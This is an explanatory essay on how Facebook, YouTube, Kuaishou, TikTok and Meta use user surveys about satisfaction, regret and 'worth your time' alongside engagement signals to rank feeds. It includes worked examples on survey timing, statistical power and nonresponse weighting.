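# Survey-based satisfaction and regret measures as alternatives to engagement metrics

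## What engagement metrics record and why platforms began to ask users

Facebook, YouTube, X and similar services hold far more posts and videos than anyone could look at, so each uses software to rank them. For most of their history, the ranking has depended mainly on how likely users were to click, watch, like, comment or share. With survey-based measures, a platform also asks some of its users whether a video satisfied them, whether a post was worth their time or whether they regret the past hour, and uses the answers to check or change the ranking. Makers of AI assistants now have the same problem, because a long conversation can mean that the assistant helped a great deal or not at all.

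### How a feed is ranked

In *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?*, Facebook staff Lada, Wang and Yan (2021) explain how the feed is sorted, using an imaginary user, Juan. The system first collects everything Juan's friends, groups and pages have posted since his last login, plus older posts he never reached, for a total of more than a thousand items. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger models then estimate how likely Juan is to like, comment on, share or otherwise interact with each remaining post. A formula combines these estimates into a ranking score, which sets the order. A last pass breaks up runs of similar content, so that Juan doesn't get one video after another.

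The formula is usually a weighted sum, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that grew out of a workshop of platform staff and academics:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Each P is the estimated probability that this user will take that action on this post, and each w is a weight that the platform sets. Changing the weights can change which post scores higher, even if the probabilities stay the same. As an invented example, suppose a friend's running video has a 20% chance of a like from Juan and a 2% chance of a comment, while an article about the Milky Way has 8% and 6%. If a comment counts five times as much as a like, the article scores higher, 0.38 to 0.30. If a comment counts only twice as much, the video scores higher, 0.24 to 0.20.

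Real formulas often have hundreds more terms. When Twitter published its formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out the high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested". The company, now X, released its feed code again in January 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). The basic design remains, and X describes the final score as a weighted combination of predicted engagement probabilities.

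Engagement is anything a user does with an item, whether lingering over a neighbour's holiday photo or typing an angry reply under it. Retention is whether users come back. Platforms use both as proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something they cannot measure directly. Lada and colleagues call their actual goal "long-term value".

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things people may mean when they complain that a platform "maximises engagement". Engagement can be a term in the ranking score. It can be the number that staff check in a one- or two-week experiment before launching a change. It can be the result a team has to show after six to twelve months, measured against a holdout, a random group of users who never got the new features. Or it can be a goal for the whole company, although the usual figures at that level are daily users and revenue. Survey answers can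 also be used at any of these levels.

### Views, then minutes

In 2010, before social feeds made the problem widely known, Google researchers Rodden, Hutchinson and Fu described the limits of usage counts in *Measuring the User Experience on a Large Scale*. They noted that page views for a feature may rise because people like it, or because a confusing interface makes them click around looking for a way out. A count of weekly users can grow even if all of last week's users have left. The researchers proposed the HEART framework, which covers happiness, engagement, adoption, retention and task success. Happiness here means what users report in surveys, and the framework gives these reports the same standing as usage counts.

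One of their examples shows both a use and a weakness of such surveys. After a redesign of iGoogle, a personalised homepage, satisfaction in a weekly survey dropped and later recovered. The team concluded that users had disliked the change only at first, and kept the design. That may well be right, but a survey inside a product reaches only the people who still use it, so the average would also have recovered if the unhappiest users had left.

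HEART was a tool for product teams choosing between designs. YouTube had the harder job of choosing videos for each viewer, and its early recommendation features aimed to increase views, which begin with a click. In a 2021 YouTube post, Cristos Goodrow, who had spent over a decade building the recommendation system, described a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on one video after another with a promising title and thumbnail, but each shows someone in a bedroom talking about the match. Those clicks looked like interest in the videos, even though the fan wanted highlights.

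Uploaders noticed what YouTube's recommendations rewarded, and some gamed them, including the "Reply Girls", whom Goodrow discussed with WNYC Studios. In 2012 YouTube admitted to creators that its old design had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and it pointedly mentioned cleavage in thumbnails. This is a Goodhart effect, in which a proxy's link to its target weakens once people optimise the proxy. For example, if teachers' pay depends on exam marks, they drill their pupils on old exam papers, and the marks rise faster than the pupils' knowledge.

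In March 2012 YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour watch time, the minutes a viewer would spend on the next video and those after it. Views fell by about 20% in a day. Goodrow recalled in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), "Everybody was going to have a heart attack!" YouTube had expected the fall. Goodrow told BusinessWorld that staff who had all worked to increase views were now going to reduce them on purpose. Total watch time rose immediately, and most of the videos with misleading thumbnails and titles began to disappear. In October YouTube extended the change to search. Cunningham and colleagues also credit the switch with a long-term gain in retention, citing Goodrow's 2021 post, but the post gives no figure for return visits.

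Goodrow liked to explain the change with a camera shop. A salesperson who recommends the camera that most people buy is using clicks. It would be better, Goodrow told WNYC Studios, if customers came back and told the shop how much they liked the camera. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't describe watch time. A customer who comes back to report is answering a survey. Watch time is closer to counting how long the camera stays in use, and YouTube filled the gap with an assumption: it told creators that more watching was a sign of happier viewers. (It added that more watching also brought more chances to earn revenue.)

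By 2021 Goodrow had dropped the assumption, writing in the post that "Not all watchtime is equal." Goodrow gave the example of staying up late watching random videos when those hours could have gone to learning a language or how to cook. The language lesson would have been endorsed use, which a person approves of on reflection, while the late nights were regretted use, which a person later wishes had been shorter or had not happened. Twenty minutes of either adds twenty minutes to total watch time. YouTube therefore began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on highly rated videos as "valued watchtime". YouTube's help pages now list two goals for the system, which are finding videos that people want to watch and long-term viewer satisfaction.

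### Facebook's paid raters and daily surveys

El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, reported that headlines that withhold what the article is about drew many clicks and so appeared higher in Facebook's feed. When the company asked people which headlines they preferred, 80% of the time they chose ones that let them decide whether to read the article before clicking.

Economists would call the clicks a revealed preference, what a person seems to want judging by their behaviour, and the survey answer a stated preference, what the person says they want. Someone who buys crisps every afternoon but tells a friend they would rather eat fruit has a revealed preference for crisps and a stated preference for fruit. When Facebook returned to the subject two years later, Fortune (2016) described its dilemma as whether to go by what people do or by what they say they want.

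Readers click on clickbait before they know what the article contains, so a click shows curiosity about the headline but very little about their opinion of the article. The survey also has a weakness, since people can say they prefer honest headlines without giving anything up. After the survey revealed the problem, Facebook first addressed it with more behavioural data. It began to check whether people stayed away reading after a click or came straight back, and whether those who clicked also liked or discussed the story.

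That approach could not help with posts that people enjoyed without interacting with them. Adam Mosseri, then head of Facebook's News Feed, told *Slate* that there are things "you loved and you were excited about, but you didn't actually interact with" (quoted in Carrigan, 2016). A formula made of likes and comments would push such posts down. So in the summer of 2014, according to Lifehacker's summary of the same profile, Facebook started the Feed Quality Panel, paying several hundred people in Knoxville to come to an office every day and give detailed feedback on their feeds.

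Worth's interview *Facebook's Adam Mosseri* describes a panel that had grown to about a thousand paid raters in the United States, Indonesia and Brazil, who spent four hours a day on 60 stories. They averaged four minutes per story and wrote a short paragraph on each. Facebook compared the raters' ranking of the stories with its software's ranking and tried to reduce the difference. The process was meant to produce considered judgements, but it was very different from how people normally read Facebook, which Mosseri described as something they do while waiting in line to buy lunch.

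Mosseri said the company judged success by "what people do", which included time spent, and by "what people say". Elin Elkehag, an audience member, then described deleting the Facebook app because it took too much time away from building a startup. Until the deletion, the company had counted that time as a good sign. Mosseri replied that the company did worry about sentiment and constantly ran surveys on it.

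Two announcements then described using survey answers in ranking. In December 2015, *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul) explained how Facebook would treat posts that spread to millions. Hoaxes were a problem because they collected reshares and comments even though people told Facebook they would rather not see them. The company was surveying tens of thousands of people a day and asked some of them which of two stories they would prefer in their feed. If a significant number preferred other posts to a particular viral one, Facebook would show the viral post lower down. A viral post that people did prefer would keep its place but not move up.

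In February 2016, Facebook made a second change and began to rank stories by both the chance that a user would want to see them and the chance that the user would act on them. Zhang and Chen, in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*, describe a panel of over a thousand people who rated their experience daily, along with a much larger general survey. Respondents gave each story one to five stars in answer to "how much did you want to see this story in your News Feed?" Facebook combined the two measures because people reported a better experience when the stories at the top were ones they would both rate highly and engage with.

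So the survey answers supplemented engagement in the formula rather than replacing it, and this is still roughly true. Meta, Facebook's parent company, lists over 100 prediction models for the feed. It puts the one that predicts whether a user will find a post "worth your time" in a second group, behind those for clicks, shares and viewing time.

### How much use engagement ranking adds

Companies have a strong reason to keep engagement in front. Several platforms have run experiments that give a random group of users a more or less chronological feed, newest posts first, and those users spend less time and come back less often. Cunningham and colleagues collected the public figures:

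| Experiment | Result for users with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Time spent down 3% after 10 days, and still falling when the test ended |
| Facebook, 2020 | Time spent down 20% on average over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | Time spent down 10% on average over three months |
| Twitter, long-term holdout begun in 2016 | About 38% fewer posts shown per day |

The 2018 and 2020 Facebook results differ by a factor of more than six. The designs were not identical, but the decline in the 2018 test had not levelled off after ten days, so a short test probably understates what a platform would lose.

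These numbers do not isolate the effect of ranking by engagement. The ordinary feed in each comparison was the full production system, which used quality terms and many other factors as well as predicted clicks and comments, and the chronological feeds usually kept some filters. The 2020 tests, which ran from 24 September to 23 December, also changed individual users' feeds without changing those of their friends and family (Cunningham 2023). If everyone's feed had become chronological, people might have posted less or posted different things, and nobody knows how that would have affected the total.

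Even with those reservations, the effect is large, and it has lasted for months or years where platforms kept the experiment going. The usage figures don't show whether people valued the lost time. In 2020 some of it moved elsewhere; Fortune (2023) reported that people without the algorithm spent more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites. A company that gives up engagement ranking while its rivals keep it can expect to lose some of its users' time to them, whether or not those users considered the time well spent.

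## What the survey questions ask and what an answer measures

A platform has to ask people to find out whether they valued their time, and companies ask quite different questions. The ones below come from item-level surveys, in which each question concerns a single post or video. The platform surveys a small random sample of users, which is an advantage over relying on likes and comments, since most of those tend to come from a small, very active group.

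| Question | Platform | What an answer mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you satisfied with this video?" | Kuaishou | Pleasure or quality at that moment |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Facebook | Fit with the user's interests |
| "Is this post worth your time?" | Facebook | Value, looking back, set against the time it took |
| "What did you think of this video?" | YouTube | An overall verdict, by any standard the viewer likes |
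| "How visually pleasing or displeasing is this Pin?" | Pinterest | The look of an image |
| "Is this kind of post good for the world?" | Facebook | An opinion about the effect on other people |

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, comes closest to asking about momentary pleasure. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Kuaishou staff, explains that the survey is meant to capture viewers' immediate experience of the current video rather than their values or their slowly changing interests. Viewers can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain", so they don't have to guess when they are unsure. The team checked the answers against behaviour and found that viewers who were dissatisfied with a video had also interacted with it less than they usually did. This offers some reassurance, but Kuaishou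 started asking because behaviour is a poor guide to satisfaction, and agreement with behaviour can't show that the survey picks up what behaviour misses.

A question about whether a video matches a user's interests can get a different answer from a question about whether they enjoyed it. A keen cyclist, for example, may find that a badly filmed race matches their interests and still not enjoy it. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) defines a match broadly, to include sound, production style, mood and motivation as well as topic. Users don't see that definition, and many may think only of the topic.

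The "worth your time" question, which Facebook introduced in 2019, requires the user to weigh a post against the minutes it took. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues collected about 76,000 answers to a video version of this question and 59,000 to the interest question, across 18 countries. They compared both with a third question, about whether users would come back for similar posts. For subjects such as learning and DIY, answers to the third question correlated more strongly with "worth your time" (0.69) than with interest (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, they correlated more strongly with interest (0.65) than with "worth your time" (0.51). A platform that replaces one question with the other will therefore probably favour somewhat different videos.

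YouTube's star rating lets viewers apply their own standards, and Pinterest deliberately kept its question about images "somewhat vague" for the same reason. Four stars for a joke can mean something different from four stars for a plumbing lesson, so YouTube also asks viewers why they gave a high or low rating. Even with an explanation, a high rating isn't evidence that a video is accurate. Goodrow pointed out that viewers may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat. YouTube has human evaluators assess the quality of information separately, and their judgements can override survey answers.

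The "good for the world" question differs from the others because a user can enjoy a furious political post and still think it does harm. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose this wording because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues add that a platform can experiment with questions until it finds an innocuous one that supports a more controversial change. Even if the change is right, the platform can't then present the survey as independent evidence that users wanted it.

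### Wording and scales

People who rate videos tend to give high scores. In 2009 YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* showed that the vast majority of rated videos had five stars. Those ratings were voluntary, and YouTube's explanation was that people rated great videos but were too indifferent to lesser ones to rate them. Surveying randomly chosen viewers should reduce this problem but doesn't remove it. Several people from the industry told Cunningham and colleagues that they found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. A video also doesn't have to be very good to be "worth your time", since even a funny ten-second clip easily qualifies.

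When most answers are at the top of the scale, a platform can still pick out bad videos, but it has trouble telling a decent one from an excellent one. Sorting the answers into two groups makes this worse. YouTube, for example, counts only videos with four or five stars towards "valued watchtime". If those videos made up 90% of watch time, valued watchtime would be nearly the same as total watch time, the metric it was meant to improve on.

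YouTube once tried a scale with the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Four of the five are favourable, so a viewer who would give almost everything five stars has to choose between them. But there is only one unfavourable option, so a bored viewer and a disgusted one would both pick "not good". The results are also hard to compare with star ratings, because the middle option on this scale is praise, which three stars out of five usually isn't.

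Small changes to a question can also change the answers. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper reported that users often answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would anger people in general. Survey researchers have long used the second, indirect form because people may be reluctant to admit things about themselves. But the two questions also differ in substance, since someone who is calm about a post on immigration may correctly expect it to enrage their neighbours. A gap between the answers could therefore come from embarrassment, a real difference between the respondent and other people, or a mistaken view of other people.

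### When the question comes

An answer also depends on when the platform asks. In a paper on the measurement of pleasure and pain, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish experienced utility, which is how good or bad something feels, from the weight people give it when they choose. Researchers can record experienced utility moment by moment or ask about it afterwards. If u(t) is the feeling at time t, with zero as neutral, then in the simplest version of their theory the total for an episode is the sum over all its moments:

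total utility = ∫ u(t) dt

Remembered utility, which is what people report afterwards, doesn't follow this sum. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant but less so for most of them. The longer trial included all the pain of the shorter one and added more, yet 69% chose the longer one when asked which to repeat.

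Kahneman and colleagues explain this with the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode roughly by the average of its most intense moment and its last moments, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Among colonoscopy patients, that average correlated at 0.67 with the later rating of the procedure, while duration correlated at only 0.03. In the experiment closest to a video feed, people watched pleasant and unpleasant film clips of about 45 or 120 seconds, and length again barely affected their ratings.

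Suppose Ana watches videos in a feed for 20 minutes at a steady +4 and stops, for a total of 80. Ben has the same 20 minutes, then scrolls for 40 more in mild boredom at −1, and finishes with a one-minute video at +4. Ben's total is 80 − 40 + 4 = 44, but his peak and end are both +4, like Ana's. If both follow the peak-end rule, they will give their sessions the same mark, and the survey won't capture the 40 minutes that Ben would have been better off without. Applying the rule to a feed is an extrapolation, because the experiments used short, uniform episodes in which people were passive, which describes one video fairly well and an hour of scrolling much less well.

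Li and colleagues base their question on experienced utility and show it while the video is still playing, once the viewer has watched seven seconds or half of it. The answer is a single reading of how the video feels so far. Someone who answers seven seconds into a three-minute video hasn't seen most of it. Bakhshi and colleagues ask their questions immediately after the video to limit memory errors. Gupta, of Facebook, said in *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (2021) that the company's surveys were largely separate from the immediate reaction to a post.

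Someone who answers a survey seconds after watching a video doesn't yet know its consequences. They may have enjoyed a recipe they haven't cooked, or an exercise for back pain that will make the pain worse. They also judge each video alone. A viewer may find each of fifty clips in a row worth thirty seconds and still wish at one in the morning that they had gone to bed. Questions about regret are meant to capture this. People asked later can take the consequences into account, but they have to rely on memory, and people remember durations poorly.

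### Asking about the week instead of the video

User-level surveys cover a session, a week or the whole platform. Some platforms ask about the last session when the user next opens the app. Much of what outsiders know about how companies use such surveys comes from the 2023 workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up. The 18 participants came from seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. They spent eight hours revising 20 draft propositions and looking for consensus. Five of the seven platforms already used item-level surveys. The write-up often does not name the platforms, so readers have to take those reports on trust. It also lists public evidence alongside them, much of it from leaked Facebook documents.

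One conclusion was that ranking changes often alter what people report about specific experiences. Meta measured these experiences with the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS), which recorded how many Facebook and Instagram users said they had encountered bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the last seven days. An internal memo called it "our north star, ground-truth measurement", according to a complaint by 33 US states reported by Business Insider. In May 2020, 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users reported in TRIPS that they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination.

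Meta's public reports gave a very different impression. They put hate speech at only 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views, as Social Media Today noted, and the states accused Meta of misrepresenting the problem. Both numbers could be correct, because one counts views and the other counts people. If 10.5 in 10,000 views contain hate speech, spread at random, someone who sees 200 posts in a week has a 19% chance of meeting at least one:

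1 − (1 − 0.00105)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.19

The definitions also differ, since the public figure covers speech that breaks Meta's rules, while the survey covers whatever the respondent considers hateful or discriminatory. A parent deciding whether to allow Instagram would probably find the share of people more useful.

In 2021 Instagram staff ran a broader survey, because TRIPS focused on rule violations. They describe it in Meta (2024), an internal presentation that became a court exhibit. The survey covered 22 kinds of bad experience, from unwanted sexual advances to the app crashing. Each respondent got questions about five of them, chosen at random, and 51.6% reported having had at least one in the past week. Compared with a holdout group, fewer ordinary users reported disturbing violence or trouble posting, but more reported concerns about their data.

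Rozen (2026) reported, apparently from the same survey, that nearly one in five users aged 13 to 15 had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition, and a Meta spokesperson stressed that the figure did not come from a review of posts. People do forget things or misremember which week they happened. But a review of posts could not have produced this figure, because only the user knows whether an image was unwanted. Mosseri also testified that most of the explicit images came through private messages, which many users don't want Meta to read.

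General satisfaction is much harder to change. Two platforms at the workshop used satisfaction surveys to evaluate their changes, and participants agreed that most ranking changes had effects too small to detect reliably. In 2018, a major change to Facebook's ranking raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. Effects on broader measures, such as wellbeing and political polarisation, were typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A standard deviation measures how much people differ from one another. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, 0.05 standard deviations is a tenth of a point.

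Some changes affect a specific experience without visibly affecting wellbeing. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of feeling worse by comparison with others fell by 2%, but general wellbeing didn't change. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election?* reports that an internal Facebook study had recommended, based on similar results, that the company stop relying on general sentiment surveys and ask about specific experiences.

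### What a null result can rule out

It is tempting to read these results as proof that ranking does no harm to wellbeing. One difficulty is sample size. Suppose a platform wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, using the usual 5% significance level and two groups of equal size. The number of answers needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. For an effect of 0.02, this gives 15.68 / 0.0004, or about 39,000 people per group. Halving the effect to 0.01 quadruples the requirement to roughly 157,000. These are completed answers. If only 2% of people respond, a platform looking for an effect of 0.02 has to ask nearly two million in each group, and the formula does nothing about any bias in who responds.

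Facebook ran a survey of this size in 2018, when it asked 100,000 people about their general wellbeing to compare its new ranking with a six-month holdout that kept the old one. It found no difference. If the groups were equal in size, the survey had a good chance of detecting an effect of about 0.018 standard deviations, so the result is decent evidence that switching to the new ranking had no large average effect on those users' wellbeing. It provides very little evidence about Facebook's overall effect on wellbeing, because both groups were using Facebook.

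These experiments have the same limit as the chronological-feed tests, because everyone else's feed does not change. Many publishers say that ranking affects what they do, but they keep writing for the old ranking during the experiment. Munger makes the same objection to Meta's experiments during the 2020 US election, which could not alter the platform's history or its effects on the people who make content. Neil Malhotra, who worked on the 2020 studies, said in Stanford Graduate School of Business's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that users with a duller feed might turn to cable TV or internet forums and find polarising material there.

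A six-week experiment is also too short to distinguish a harmless ranking from one that does a little damage every month. In the 2020 experiments, changing Facebook's ranking for six weeks shifted affective polarisation, the dislike people feel for the other political side, by less than 0.03 standard deviations. Cunningham compared this with a nationwide rise of 1.1 standard deviations. An effect of 0.03 every six weeks would reach 1.1 in a little over four years if it kept adding up. Nobody has shown that such effects do add up, and Cunningham doubts for other reasons that social media contributed much to the rise.

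Finally, an average can hide a large effect on a few people. A change of 0.02 standard deviations across all users might be 0.2 for a tenth of them and nothing for the rest. Diet videos are fine for most viewers but may be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. In Instagram's 2021 survey, 27.4% of girls aged 13 to 15 said that other people's posts had made them feel worse about themselves in the past week, compared with 14.6% of boys. If a ranking change affects those girls by only 0.02 standard deviations, a platform would need tens of thousands of answers from them alone to tell whether it helps or hurts them.

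## How a few answers become a prediction for every post and video

A platform can use average survey answers to check whether a new ranking beats the old one, but not to put a feed in order. To rank the 500 posts waiting for Juan, Facebook needs to estimate how he would rate each one before he has seen it. Companies that use surveys in ranking get these estimates in much the same way. They ask a question after a random sample of views, adjust the answers for people who ignored the question, and train a model on the result. The model then predicts every user's answer for every post or video, including the vast majority that no survey covered.

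The model has very few survey answers to learn from. At Kuaishou, according to Li and colleagues, the question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a response, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer. Someone who watches 100 videos a day would answer at most about once every 100 days. Every view, by contrast, produces a watch time. Kuaishou could ask more often, but each question interrupts the viewer. The method is still workable because the platforms are so large. Even at this rate, a billion views would yield up to 100,000 answers.

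Even with random sampling and more answers, a platform can only ask viewers about videos that its existing ranking showed them. Kuaishou also waits before asking, so it never surveys someone who swipes away in disgust after a second or two. Its model has to predict what these viewers think from the answers of people who stayed.

### Correcting for people who don't answer

If the people who respond differ from those who don't, the answers will suffer from nonresponse bias. The usual correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which survey researchers used long before video platforms did. Suppose a platform asks its question after N views. Let sᵢ be the answer that the viewer would give after view i, let pᵢ be the probability that they respond, and let rᵢ be 1 if they do respond and 0 if they don't. The platform wants the average of sᵢ over all N views, but it only sees sᵢ where rᵢ is 1. So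 it divides each answer by the probability of getting it:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ rᵢ sᵢ / pᵢ

The expected value of rᵢ is pᵢ, so each term in the sum has the expected value pᵢ × sᵢ / pᵢ = sᵢ, and the estimate is right on average. A respondent who had a 1% chance of responding counts for 100 people, themselves and 99 similar people who did not respond.

For example, suppose a platform surveys viewers after 10,000 views, of which 6,000 left the viewer satisfied and 4,000 left the viewer dissatisfied. Satisfied viewers respond 2% of the time and dissatisfied viewers 1% of the time, so the platform gets 120 satisfied answers and 40 dissatisfied ones. It would then estimate that 75% of views were satisfying, instead of the true 60%. Weighting each satisfied answer by 50 and each dissatisfied one by 100 brings the totals to 6,000 and 4,000, which gives the correct estimate.

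The correction works perfectly here only because the example supplies the two response rates. A real platform can't know them, since it has no idea which of the silent viewers were satisfied. It has to estimate each person's chance of responding from things it knows about everyone, such as how often they open the app. Suppose half of the 10,000 views come from frequent users, who are satisfied 80% of the time, and half from occasional users, who are satisfied 40% of the time. Within both groups, satisfied viewers still respond twice as often. The platform would then see this:

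| | Views | Satisfied answers | Dissatisfied answers | Response rate | Weight per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 5,000 | 80 | 10 | 1.8% | 55.6 |
| Occasional users | 5,000 | 40 | 30 | 1.4% | 71.4 |

The weighted estimate is 73%, barely better than the uncorrected 75%. Weighting corrects the balance between frequent and occasional users but not the imbalance within each group, because the platform can't observe anything that distinguishes a satisfied frequent user who stays silent from a dissatisfied one. Better information about users would help only to the extent that it predicts who is satisfied.

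In 2020, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google tried the correction on a large recommendation service. In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, they found that users responded to roughly 2% of surveys and that response rates rose with satisfaction. A model trained on the raw answers would therefore learn mostly from satisfied users. The team built a neural network with two outputs. They trained the first on every survey shown, answered or not, to estimate the probability that a given user would respond to a survey about a given item. They trained the second only on answered surveys to estimate the rating, weighting each answer by the inverse of the estimated probability.

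When 98% of surveys go unanswered, a model can be 98% accurate by predicting that nobody will respond. The researchers therefore trained the first output on equal numbers of answered and ignored surveys, then rescaled its estimates to match the true response rate. They also capped the weights at both ends, using the 25th and 75th percentiles of the predicted response rates. Without a cap, a user with a 0.1% chance of responding would count for 1,000 people, so one careless tap could distort the model. The caps make training more stable but reintroduce some bias, because the people least likely to respond count for less than their full weight.

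The weighted model made smaller errors on groups with low response rates and did no worse on the others. When the service used it to rank recommendations, unsatisfying engagement fell overall. It fell most among users who seldom answered surveys and rose slightly among those who answered most, which is roughly what should happen if the old model had given too much weight to keen respondents. However, the error figures come only from people who answered, so they don't show how well the model predicts the missing ratings. To collect some of those ratings, a platform would have to do something like pay a random group of users to answer every time.

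TikTok uses the same correction. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes one survey that asks viewers whether they liked a video and another that asks whether it is suitable for TikTok and, if they say no, why. A separate model predicts who will submit an answer, and one of its most important inputs is the number of surveys a user has submitted before. That input should help identify people who enjoy surveys in general, but it is less useful for identifying someone who answers only when a video delights them. After TikTok launched its survey model, reports of videos fell by 1.75%, dislikes fell by 2.57%, and the rate at which survey respondents called videos inappropriate fell by 2.06%. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed.

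### YouTube's predicted ratings

YouTube was predicting survey answers by 2019. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranking system with several competing objectives. Cunningham and colleagues identify the system as YouTube's and note that its "satisfaction objectives" include survey data. A single network makes many predictions at once, using a set of smaller networks called experts. Each prediction task has its own gate, which determines how much it draws on each expert. This design suits survey answers, which are scarce, because the part of the network that predicts ratings can use what the rest has learned about tennis videos from millions of clicks, without treating a click as equivalent to a good rating.

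Two years later, YouTube explained how this relates to valued watchtime, the minutes spent on highly rated videos. Most viewers never rate the video, so YouTube trained a model to predict how everyone would answer. YouTube keeps some answers out of the training data and checks the predictions against them. This is a good way to detect whether the model has memorised its training data, but it doesn't test the predictions for people who don't respond, because the held-back answers also come from people who chose to.

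Google researchers went a step further and trained a recommender to seek out satisfying items, in work that Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, first presented at a workshop. They don't name the service, but like YouTube it has a five-point survey and treats 4 and 5 as satisfied. The recommender uses reinforcement learning, in which a program makes choices, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat the choices that earned more. Here the choice is which items to nominate for the final ranking, and the reward had previously depended on engagement alone. The new version multiplies two terms:

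reward = engagement × predicted satisfaction

Simply multiplying engagement by the predicted probability of satisfaction reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. The team got better results by also setting the reward to zero whenever that probability was below 0.75. If engagement is measured in minutes, a ten-minute view with a probability of 0.9 has a reward of 9, while one with a probability of 0.7 has a reward of 0 instead of 7.

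The full version of the paper, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (2025), also shows why the researchers wanted survey answers. In more than two million rated interactions, people who had finished the same proportion of an item reported very different levels of satisfaction. Dissatisfied answers were relatively rare, so a model could have simply predicted that everyone was satisfied. To prevent this, the team gave each dissatisfied answer three to five times the normal weight.

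The paper's model predicted satisfaction as well from the user's history and current context alone as it did from the item, its creator and the time spent on it, and it did best with both kinds of information. Some users, or some moments, may be easier to please. These differences help a model predict survey answers but not rank videos, because the user and the moment are the same for every candidate. If Ana gives five stars to nearly everything, a model can predict her ratings very well without being able to predict which of two videos she would prefer.

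The researchers tested the recommender on live users for over a month. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Both measures rely on predicted answers, though from a different model, so changes in users' own survey answers and dislikes are stronger evidence. Five-star answers rose by 0.48%, one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%, and dislikes fell by 1.11%. The fall in dislikes, which the model had not used in training, makes it less likely that the model had learned only to improve survey answers.

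YouTube still lists satisfaction surveys among its eight primary signals, which also include likes, dislikes and search history. It says the surveys help the system understand "satisfaction, not just watch time". The homepage relies mainly on watch history, and a user who turns that off and has little earlier history gets no recommended videos there. YouTube can use surveys to learn what generally satisfies viewers, but it still needs data on each viewer's behaviour to predict what that person would find satisfying.

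### Recent designs at Meta, Kuaishou and Pinterest

In January 2026, Meta described a relatively simple way to use the little data that surveys provide. Its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model is a light layer on top of the large model that already ranks Reels, Facebook's short videos. The UTIS layer takes in the large model's predictions of actions such as likes, shares and watch time, along with some new features. It learns from the survey answers which combinations of these inputs indicate that a video matches the user's interests. For example, it might find that people who are likely to finish a video but unlikely to like or share it usually report a poor match. Because the layer doesn't have to learn about videos from scratch, it can learn a lot from the thousands of answers Meta collects each day. Meta weights those answers to account for sampling and nonresponse.

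Compared with Meta's earlier rules for guessing interests, UTIS raised precision from 48.3% to 63.2%. Precision is the share of videos labelled as a match that users said were a match. Recall, the share of real matches that the model finds, went from 45.4% to 66.1%, and overall accuracy went from 59.5% to 71.5%. If all of these figures come from the same test data, they imply that about 39% of the videos were matches, and it is possible to reconstruct what happened to every 1,000 of them:

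| Out of 1,000 videos | Earlier rules | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Matches found | 178 | 260 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 133 |
| Wrongly labelled as matches | 191 | 151 |
| Correctly rejected | 416 | 456 |

A rule that rejected every video would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rules. UTIS is clearly more accurate, though more than a third of the videos it labels as matches are not matches.

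Meta gives a modest boost to videos with a high UTIS score and demotes those with a low one. In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Meta also uses UTIS predictions as training labels for models that choose candidate videos earlier in the process. Because those models learn from predicted survey answers, they can reproduce UTIS's systematic errors.

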